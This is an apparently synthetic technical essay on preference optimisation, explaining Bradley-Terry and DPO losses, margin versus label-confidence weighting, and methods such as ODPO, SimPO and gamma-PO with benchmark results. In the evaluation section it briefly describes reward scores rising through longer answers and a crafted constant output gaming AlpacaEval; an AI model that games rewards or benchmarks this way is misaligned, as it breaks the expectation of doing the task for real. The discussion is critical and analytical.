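# Weighting preference pairs by margin and confidence in preference optimisation

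## Preference pairs and the loss that sees only the winner

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model that can already answer questions towards the kind of answer people like. They use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these pairs to give any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

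In their standard forms, both methods use only which response won, not how much better it was or how certain that judgement is. Many researchers have tried to add this information, but they disagree about which pairs should then count most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites some work in which larger quality gaps between the two responses improve DPO and other work in which moderate gaps do better.

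### What a preference pair records

In the classic procedure, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales with no tie option. Most developers then reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Other pairs need no annotator. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. Most popular DPO datasets are now built by having a strong language model rate the outputs of other models. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

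Recording only the winner of a preference pair discards how much better it was, as two examples from the annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) show. Annotators had to call one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie. The first prompt asks for a description of photosynthesis and how light intensity affects it. Both responses are correct, but one has a tidier layout and a few more facts. The guidelines class it as slightly better, a grade reserved for pairs that do not differ in correctness or in following instructions. The second prompt asks for four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. One response does this, listing trees, algae, green spaces and indoor plants. The other uses capital letters and recommends respiration and exercise,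 which consume oxygen. The guidelines class the first of these responses as much better.

Once a developer has stripped the grades, the two records have the same form: a prompt, a winner and a loser.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

The standard losses rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward r, the chance depends only on the difference between the rewards:

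P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

For a reward model, let x stand for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and r_θ(x, y) for the score that the model with parameters θ gives to response y. The loss on one pair is

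L_RM = −log σ( r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻) )

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the recorded result. Training lowers its average over the dataset.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent the size of a win, since a clear win is one that nearly every judge would call the same way. Suppose 100 people judged the photosynthesis pair and 60 chose the tidier response. The average loss would then be lowest at a reward difference of log(60/40), about 0.41. If 95 chose it, the best difference would be about 2.94. *GaugeVLM* (2026), a paper on teaching spatial judgement to models that handle images and text, proves that the loss recovers the true difference when labels vary at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, but that a pair's label holds no information about magnitude if it always falls the same way.

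Most preference datasets are of the second kind, with one label per pair. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators per pair, but even they averaged the grades into a single label. With one fixed label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, for the photosynthesis pair just as for the oxygen list. A model can still learn indirectly that two responses are close in quality, because similar pairs may carry opposite labels and generalising across them keeps its scores closer together. This depends on having enough similar pairs.

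### The DPO loss and its gradient

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a loss that keeps the Bradley-Terry probability and replaces the reward with a quantity computed from the language model itself. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model in training assigns to response y. Let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π_θ has moved from π_ref. The positive number β is therefore the price of moving away from the reference model. Lambert works through the derivation line by line. For a given reward r, the best possible model is

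π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ( log π_opt(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training in place of π_opt, yields the DPO loss:

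L_DPO = −log σ(z)

z = β · ( log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · ( log π_θ(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x) )

Each bracket is a log-ratio, which measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. So z is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and it is positive when training has made the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z). The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing, so the chain rule gives

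∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−z) · ( ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x) )

The last bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−z) scales the update. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, and that of the rejected one falls further.

At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so every pair has z = 0 and a factor of 0.5, however clearly the chosen response won. The factor falls to about 0.12 at z = 2 and about 0.02 at z = 4. On a pair where the model has moved the wrong way, to z = −2, it rises to 0.88. With β = 0.1, z = 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 20, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of nearly half a billion. Spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, that is an average shift in log-probability of only 0.05 per token.

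Lambert writes that DPO gives every pair equal weight. This is true of the labels, and of the factors at the first step. Later the factors differ a great deal, but they depend on how well the model already fits each pair, and the clarity of the judgement matters only through its effect on that fit. Suppose training soon brings the oxygen list to z = 2 while the photosynthesis pair stays near 0. The photosynthesis pair, a near-tie, then has about four times the factor of the oxygen list, a decisive win. A mislabelled pair can have an even larger factor, because if the rest of the data pulls against it, its z goes negative and its factor climbs towards 1. A correctly labelled pair that is hard to learn would have the same factor.

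Two pairs with the same factor can still affect the model differently. *GaugeVLM* points out that the gradient also depends on how the model's outputs respond to its parameters, which is the bracket in the formula above. When two responses share most of their wording, the two terms in that bracket partly cancel.

### Four quantities that papers call "margin"

Researchers who want to supply the missing information have four different things to choose from, and the literature often runs them together.

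Preference strength is the annotator's statement of how much better one response is, such as "slightly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records the direction of the preference as +1 or −1 and, separately, its strength as a whole number starting from 1. These grades have an order but no natural spacing, so someone has to decide how many times stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". By default, the paper uses the whole numbers unchanged. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier method.

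An external margin is the difference between the scores that something other than the model in training, usually a reward model or an AI judge, gives the two responses. The implicit margin is z, the score difference implied by the trained model's probabilities. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the same formula under that name. An external margin normally stays fixed during training, while the implicit margin starts at zero and changes with every update. The implicit margin therefore reflects the state of the model at least as much as the quality of the responses.

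Label confidence is an estimate of how likely the recorded winner is to be the right one. It can be high even when the winner is only slightly better. Wang and colleagues' annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, they still consistently preferred one response. Confidence can also be low when annotators report strong preferences. If a pair received grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, some annotators had strong preferences but they disagreed about which response was better, and the team discarded such pairs.

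Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example in which a large external margin came with a negative implicit margin and an unreliable label. A reward model scored the chosen response 6.2 points above the rejected one, but the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. The rejected response contained the correct answer, so the implicit margin had the right sign and the label deserved no confidence. Such conflicts are common enough that *Less is More* (2025), which plots external and implicit margins against each other, recommends combining several sources before trusting any of them.

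Treating margin and confidence as one quantity would be justified if the Bradley-Terry model held and the external margin were the true reward difference. The probability that a judge picks the better response would then be σ of that margin. This does not hold when the scorer is wrong, or when judges do not disagree in the way the model assumes, as when every annotator notices the same trivial formatting flaw.

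Inconsistent use of the word "margin" adds to the confusion. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), "margin" on its own means the trained model's own score difference, while Wang and colleagues use it for the annotators' grade. The "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* multiplies the loss by the grade rather than subtracting a margin.

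### Multiply, subtract or drop

That last difference matters, because the same grade does different work depending on where it enters the loss. The simplest option is a pair weight w, which multiplies the loss:

−w · log σ(z), with gradient factor w · σ(−z)

Wang and colleagues describe this as equivalent to showing the model the more decisive pairs more often. The second option is a target margin m, which goes inside the logistic function:

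−log σ(z − m), with gradient factor σ(m − z)

Now the chosen response has to lead by m more before the loss becomes small. *GaugeVLM* stresses that the target is a threshold, not a value to match. The loss keeps falling after the model passes it. Both formulas apply equally to a reward model, with the score difference in place of z.

Take grades of 1 for a slight win and 3 for a decisive one. The gradient factors then come out as follows.

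| Treatment of the pair | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, or weight 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weight 3 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Target margin 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Target margin 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With weights, the decisive pair has three times the factor of the slight one at every value of z. With target margins, the ratio is only 1.3 at the start, but it rises to 2.7 at z = 2 and nearly 6 at z = 4. A target margin can never push a factor above 1, but it keeps the factor for decisive pairs high long after it would have become small under the plain loss.

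The third option is to drop pairs, which gives them a weight of zero. Published filters use quite different quantities to decide which pairs to drop. Wang and colleagues removed 10% of their pairs because the annotators' grades were too spread out, and another 22% because the average grade rounded to zero, so their filter uses label confidence. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, keep a pair only if an AI judge's ratings of the two responses differ by at least a set amount, which is an external margin. Huang and colleagues rank pairs by the size of the external margin minus the size of the implicit one, and in one experiment train on the top 40%.

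### How the experiments keep score

Papers on pair weighting mostly report one of three measures, each with a known blind spot.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher, and the overall result is the mean over four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) observes that this kind of accuracy depends on the sign of the score difference and ignores its size. That makes it an odd measure for methods designed to get sizes right. It also treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, whereas *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no damage in later training and a few help.

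Accuracy is also an unreliable predictor of how useful a reward model will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models of that time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly fixes this. It sets one correct response against three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%, and adds questions with several equally good answers. On those questions, a reward model does well only if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Scores on the new benchmark correlate better with later performance, but Malik and colleagues still warn against choosing a reward model just because it scores highest, since results can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different model families.

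For language models, the standard measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average probability that it prefers the system under test. But judge models favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with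 Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length correction adjusts only for length. Tsai and colleagues cite an attack in which a system that returned the same crafted text to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, finds that most judges favour answers from related models more than human raters do. Small differences may also be noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a Gemini judge reversed its ranking of two Llama models in four of ten re-runs. The win rate also depends on the judge and the baseline, which vary from paper to paper, so 45% in one paper may not be comparable with 45% in another.

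The cheapest way to evaluate the trained model is to score its answers with a reward model and report the average score or the share of wins. However, the score can rise while the answers get worse. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter model in separate runs. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but performance on outside tests kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. Answer length is a common cause of misleading scores. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by encouraging longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

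The risk is greater when the model that supplied the external margins for training also judges the result, because its errors then affect both training and evaluation. AI judges bring a similar problem. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o both to rate their training pairs and to judge the final answers. They cite an estimate that a judge's bias towards models trained on data it generated averages about 24%, compared with 3% to 9% when the judge and the data generator are different models from the same family.

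## The case for giving decisive wins more weight or a larger target

The simplest view is that clear wins should count most. An annotator who marks a response "much better" gives the developer more information than one who marks it "better". On this view, a model should learn to separate the two responses in a pair more widely when the label is "much better".

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) illustrates the problem with an agent crossing a small grid. One route uses only good squares, a second passes through bad orange squares, and a third passes through red squares, which are slightly worse than orange. Anyone comparing the routes would call the first far better than the other two. But if each comparison records only a winner, the Bradley-Terry loss treats the gap between the good and orange routes the same as the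 gap between the orange and red routes. With no other information, the best estimate puts the orange route halfway between the other two.

This kind of mistake matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of reward differences. For the optimal model under RLHF, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(d/β). If a reward model separates the two photosynthesis answers as widely as the two oxygen lists, the language model gains as much reward from a tidier layout as from not recommending respiration as a source of oxygen.

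### Strength labels in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta tried to prevent this when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and turned each grade into a target margin in the reward-model loss.

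The team tested a small and a large set of targets on its helpfulness reward model. The last three columns give the percentage of held-out pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| Annotator's grade | Small target | Large target | Accuracy, no target | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
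| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

As the theory predicts, the gain is largest on the clearest wins, at 1.6 points. Overall it is only half a point. Meta held out 1,000 examples per batch, so the test set had at most about 14,000 pairs and each overall accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three versions are somewhat more reliable than that because all three were tested on the same pairs. With the large targets, accuracy on near-ties was slightly lower than with the plain loss.

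*Llama 2* justifies this trade-off by arguing that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, and notes that annotators agreed more often on those pairs. However, the target margin also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, and larger targets did so more strongly. The paper warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such shifts, and recommends more work on calibrating rewards.

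Meta dropped the margin term a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that a large dataset contains many similar pairs with conflicting labels, from which the plain loss can learn that two responses are close. Near-ties had also become more common as the chat models improved, and Llama 2's scheme gave them a target of zero, which left the plain loss unchanged.

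Meta still used strength labels for Llama 3, though. Annotators graded every preference on four levels, and the team trained both its reward model and its DPO models only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". In effect, the top two grades had a weight of 1 and the bottom two a weight of 0. After this filtering, a target margin would have had only two grades to distinguish. So the decision to remove the margin is evidence against one way of using strength labels, while the filter is itself a crude way of giving decisive wins more weight. Lambert, who also records the removal, writes that the use of preference strength "has not converged as a standard practice".

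### Three losses on the same data

The most direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained reward models on the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. They compared the plain loss, a loss with a target margin equal to the pair's grade (1, 2 or 3), and a loss weighted by that grade, which they call Scaled Bradley-Terry. Each reward model started from either Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or a regression model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The scores are overall RewardBench accuracies.

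| Loss | Starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Target margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Pair weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting the pairs gave the highest score from both starting points. The regression model scored 93.0 before any further training, and only weighting the pairs improved on that. ExPO, which moves the model's parameters further in the direction they had already changed, then raised the best model's score to 94.1, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

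The category scores are less uniform. In the first column, the pair weight beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on hard chat and 2.7 on safety, but scored 1.9 lower on reasoning. The target margin gained more on safety, 4.1 points, but its losses on hard chat and reasoning cancelled that gain.

The overall lead of 1.0 to 1.2 points is small for this benchmark. With 2,985 prompts and accuracy near 92%, the standard error would be about 0.5 points even if every prompt counted equally. The team also evaluated four checkpoints for each loss on RewardBench and reported the best, so every figure partly reflects luck. For comparison, when the team retrained its 93.7 model without 42 training prompts that shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts, the score fell to 93.3. Together, the two columns favour the pair weight over the plain loss, but the target margin's 0.3-point lead in the second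 column means little.

### Where each loss puts its effort

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a table of eight cases, which combine four reward-model score differences (3, 1, −1 and −3) with two annotator grades (1 and 3). The score difference is positive when the reward model ranks the pair correctly and negative when it doesn't. The table below rounds their losses and adds the gradient factors.

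| Score difference | Grade | Plain loss | Loss with target | Loss with weight | Factor with target | Factor with weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
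| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The team's main example is the fourth row, where the reward model ranks a decisive pair correctly, but by only 1 point. With a target of 3, the loss is log(1 + e²), or 2.13, the same as for the wrong ranking in the fifth row. With the pair weight, the loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. Wang and colleagues argue that the high loss under the target margin could lead the model to abandon correct predictions, whereas the pair weight keeps the loss on all four correct rankings below 1.

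This overstates the contrast. The pair weight also triples the loss on a correct ranking with grade 3. That loss stays below 1 in the table only because every correct ranking there has a difference of at least 1. At a difference of 0.1, it would be 1.93. The gradient factors in the fourth row are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.81, and both losses push the scores further apart in the right direction. A target margin could reverse a correct ranking only indirectly, through its effect on other pairs.

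The second and last rows show a larger difference. When the reward model already ranks a decisive pair correctly by 3 points, the gradient factor is 0.50 with a target margin and 0.14 with a pair weight. When the model ranks the pair wrongly by 3 points, the factors are 1.00 and 2.86. A target margin therefore puts much of its extra effort into decisive pairs the model already ranks correctly, while a pair weight puts it into those the model ranks wrongly. RewardBench counts only correct rankings, which favours the pair weight.

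Giving strong preferences more weight in the loss may also reduce the influence of bad labels, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. Part of the benefit would then come from the grade indicating how likely the label is to be correct, and would remain even if the size of the win carried no other useful information.

Neither method keeps scores within a meaningful range. The team's best model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be a chosen one as a rejected one.

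### Numbers chosen by hand

Both methods depend on the numbers developers assign to the grades. Llama 2's two sets of targets differed by a factor of three. The scheme of 1, 3 and 10 mentioned earlier spreads the grades much further apart than HelpSteer2-Preference's 1, 2 and 3.

The choice of weights can greatly change how much slight preferences count in training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they make up about 43% of the pairs that have a winner. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades of preference, from slightest to strongest, reduce their share of the total weight to between 20% and 27%, depending on how the remaining pairs divide between the two higher grades. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 reduce it to between 7% and 20%.

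*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that these losses don't follow from any model of how people make graded choices, and that developers have no principled way to pick the numbers in them. A simple check supports the first point. If σ(r_A − r_B − m), with a target margin m, were the probability that A beats B, then the probabilities that A wins and that B wins would add up to 1. But with equal rewards and a target margin of 3, each is 0.047, for a total of about 0.095. The paper instead proposes learning the spacing between grades from the data with an ordinal model.

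Developers could instead ask annotators to rate each response separately, then use the difference between the two ratings as the target margin. In Lambert's example, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3. This gives a number for every pair, but the choice of scale is still arbitrary, and separate ratings can miss differences that a direct comparison reveals. When Wang and colleagues built pairs and weights from HelpSteer2's separate helpfulness ratings, their reward model scored 92.9, slightly below the regression model it started from and below the 93.7 it had reached with direct comparisons.

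Large targets may also make a reward model's other judgements sensitive to small changes in its strong preferences. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows this sensitivity with three options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating C multiplied by the odds of C beating B. If C beats B 2% of the time, lowering A's probability of beating C from 99.99% to 98.01% lowers its probability of beating B from 99.5% to 50.1%. This is a general property of the Bradley-Terry model and the example does not test target margins, but target margins do encourage the extreme score differences at which the sensitivity appears.

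### Target margins without a reward model: ODPO and SimPO

The same idea applies to DPO. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO) in 2024. The offset is a target for the implicit margin z, and it is larger when the chosen response won by more.

The offset's effect depends on β, because z is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, reaching a target of 3 requires a log-ratio difference of 30. With β = 0.001, it requires a difference of 3,000, which no ordinary training run will produce.

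This may help to explain the disappointing results Wang and colleagues got when they also trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with DPO versions of their three losses. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% with target margins and 41.0% with pair weights, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, all below the model's 55.7 before training. The pair weight did best on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations, at 8.74 out of 10 against 8.66 for plain DPO, but the team had also used MT-Bench to choose its checkpoints. The team concluded that the weighted version performs best, but there was no reliable difference between the scores.

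The best run with target margins used a penalty of 0.001. If this is the β of the DPO formula, as it normally is, a log-ratio difference of 20 gives a z of only 0.02. The gradient factors then stay near their initial values of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for targets of 1, 2 and 3. In that case, the target margins would have acted as mild pair weights, with a decisive win counting only 1.3 times as much as a slight one.

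SimPO, another method from 2024, uses a target margin in a different way. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give its loss as

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π_θ(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π_θ(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. SimPO has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, which stops long responses from getting lower scores merely because they contain more tokens. With β = 10 and γ = 1, for example, the average log-probability of the chosen response has to exceed that of the rejected one by 0.1 to meet the target, so its tokens must be about 10% more probable on (geometric) average.

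γ raises the target margin by the same amount for every pair, so it does not distinguish decisive wins from narrow ones. It does, however, shift relative weight in the gradient toward pairs the model already ranks correctly. The gradient factor of a pair the model ranks badly wrong is already near 1 and can hardly rise, while that of a pair it ranks comfortably right is multiplied by nearly e^γ.

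SimPO often does better than DPO, but this is weak evidence that the target margin helps, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adjusts for length. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-controlled win rate of 54.3% with SimPO, compared with 46.8% with DPO. On Arena Hard, SimPO scored slightly lower than DPO with the same model and 5 points lower with a Gemma 2 model.

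Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LRHP*, tested whether giving each pair its own target improves on SimPO's constant target, γ. Annotators graded about 3,200 pairs on a four-point scale like Llama 2's. The team had already trained a model on 849,000 pairs to tell which of two responses people preferred, and they trained it further on 3,000 of the graded pairs to predict the grade. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the annotators' grades. The team then used the model's predictions in place of γ. On Llama 3, the length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 45.6% and the Arena Hard score from 33.8 to 35.7. On Mistral, the win rate rose from 32.1% to 34.2% and the Arena Hard score from 21.0 to 22.8.

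The team trained a second predictor on the same grades but without the 849,000 pairs, and it correlated less well with the annotators. Its results were mixed, including a drop on Llama 3 to 43.2% and 31.4. This suggests that targets for individual pairs help only when they are accurate enough. The evidence is modest, since the gains are small and Wang, Gan and colleagues took some baseline results from the original SimPO paper instead of rerunning them.

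### γ-PO: letting the model set its own targets

γ-PO, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, needs no strength labels. It gives a larger target to pairs that the language model already separates widely and a smaller one to pairs that it barely separates. The reasoning is that a small score difference signals an ambiguous or mislabelled pair. Their example is a question about relieving work stress. A choice between going hiking and doing stretches is ambiguous, while a choice between hiking and drinking more alcohol is clear.

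For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the current score difference z_i of every pair, using the SimPO or the DPO score.
2. Add score differences from recent batches, to make a pool of n = 256.
3. Divide a fixed total target among the pairs in the pool. Pair i gets γ_i = n · p_i · γ₀, where the shares p_i add up to 1, so the average target is always γ₀.
4. Put γ_i into the loss −log σ(z_i − γ_i) and update the language model.

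The third step chooses the shares that minimise

average of −log σ(z_i − γ_i) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform)

Lowering a pair's target reduces the first term, and the reduction is greatest for pairs with small or negative score differences. Since the total is fixed, lowering the targets of those pairs raises the targets of the others. The second term measures how unequal the shares are, and the positive number τ controls how strongly inequality is penalised. Twenty rounds of a simple update bring the shares close to their best values.

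We can work out how unequal the targets become. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each share has to be the same for all pairs, which gives

p_i ∝ exp( −γ₀ · σ(γ_i − z_i) / τ )

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest target is at most exp(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. For Llama 3, Sun and colleagues list γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which limits the difference to 4%. SimPO's public code takes the target as a ratio to β, so with β = 10 the listed 0.4 may mean a γ₀ of 4, which would raise the limit to 49%.

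Even with the larger figure, the method does little to suppress ambiguous pairs. Suppose half of the pairs in the pool have a score difference of 0 and the other half a difference of 8. Their targets are then about 3.3 and 4.7, instead of 4 for both. The gradient factor of the ambiguous pairs falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, while that of the clear pairs doubles from 0.018 to 0.037. The ambiguous pairs still have about 26 times the influence of the clear ones.

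Sun and colleagues also describe γ-PO as a form of label smoothing, which allows for a probability ε that each label is wrong. They argue that γ-PO automatically gives ambiguous pairs a larger ε. But for pairs that the model ranks correctly, their formula makes ε a positive multiple of γ_i − γ₀. ε is then negative for the ambiguous pairs, whose targets are below average, so it cannot be a probability.

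The benchmark results are better than this analysis would suggest. The table compares SimPO with and without the adaptive targets.

| Base model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 54.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 48.7 | 31.5 → 37.3 | 44.1 → 47.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 29.3 → 31.2 | 30.8 → 33.0 | 20.7 → 22.9 | 26.9 → 29.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.9 → 72.0 | 64.5 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 62.0 | 63.6 → 66.6 |
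| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 33.3 → 39.0 | 28.2 → 34.3 | 59.0 → 64.8 | 40.2 → 46.0 |

All twelve scores rose, and training took only 0.5% longer on average. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% matches the average of twelve relative gains, each over the best competing method on that measure, whereas this table shows gains in points.

On three of the four models, the length-controlled win rate rose by only 1 to 2 points, which is within the noise because the AlpacaEval results have standard errors of about 1.4 points. The gains on Arena Hard are larger, but on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 they partly make up for SimPO scoring below DPO. τ also needs tuning for each model, and its value ranged from 3 to 20. On Gemma 2, scores on these benchmarks peaked at τ = 20, the value used for the reported result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds a setting to tune and that the benchmarks are sensitive to details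 such as the version of the evaluation software.

γ-PO's central assumption is that the model's own score difference shows which labels to trust. The team had another measure available. To build each pair, it had the base model write five responses to a prompt, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and kept the highest and the lowest. Every pair therefore had an external margin, but γ-PO ignores it when setting targets. A pair can have a large external margin and still look ambiguous to γ-PO because the language model has not yet learned to separate the two responses.

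The model's errors could then reinforce themselves. Suppose the labels tend to favour long answers regardless of quality. The language model learns this pattern and separates such pairs widely. γ-PO gives them larger targets, which keeps their gradient factors higher and widens the separation further. A correctly labelled pair that goes against the pattern gets a smaller target. The fixed total and the penalty on inequality limit this feedback, but they treat justified and mistaken score differences the same way.

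The paper's test with wrong labels is inconclusive. Sun and colleagues flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random and retrained Mistral. γ-PO still had the highest average, 24.7 against 23.1 for SimPO at the 20% rate, but its lead had shrunk from 2.1 points to 1.6, so the wrong labels lowered its average slightly more than SimPO's. Random errors are also easier for such a method to handle than a consistent bias towards long answers, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn and then apply with confidence to new pairs.

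## The case for weighting pairs by confidence in the label

Some recorded winners are wrong, and one school of thought treats this as the main problem. On this view, a doubtful label should count for less, whatever the true size of the win, and a narrow win deserves full weight if nearly every annotator would pick the same winner. At the other extreme, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) shows a pair with identical responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on chatbot replies. Both responses read "You're welcome.", yet one is labelled "chosen".

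A short calculation shows how much a doubtful label should count. Let p be the probability that the recorded winner is the better response. If it is, the DPO update should pull towards it with factor σ(−z). If it isn't, the update should pull the other way with factor σ(z). The average pull is

p · σ(−z) − (1 − p) · σ(z) = p − σ(z)

At the first step z is 0, so the pull is p − ½, which is half of 2p − 1. A pair with p = 0.5 should therefore have no influence, and one with p = 0.75 should have half the influence of a pair with p = 1. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain p.

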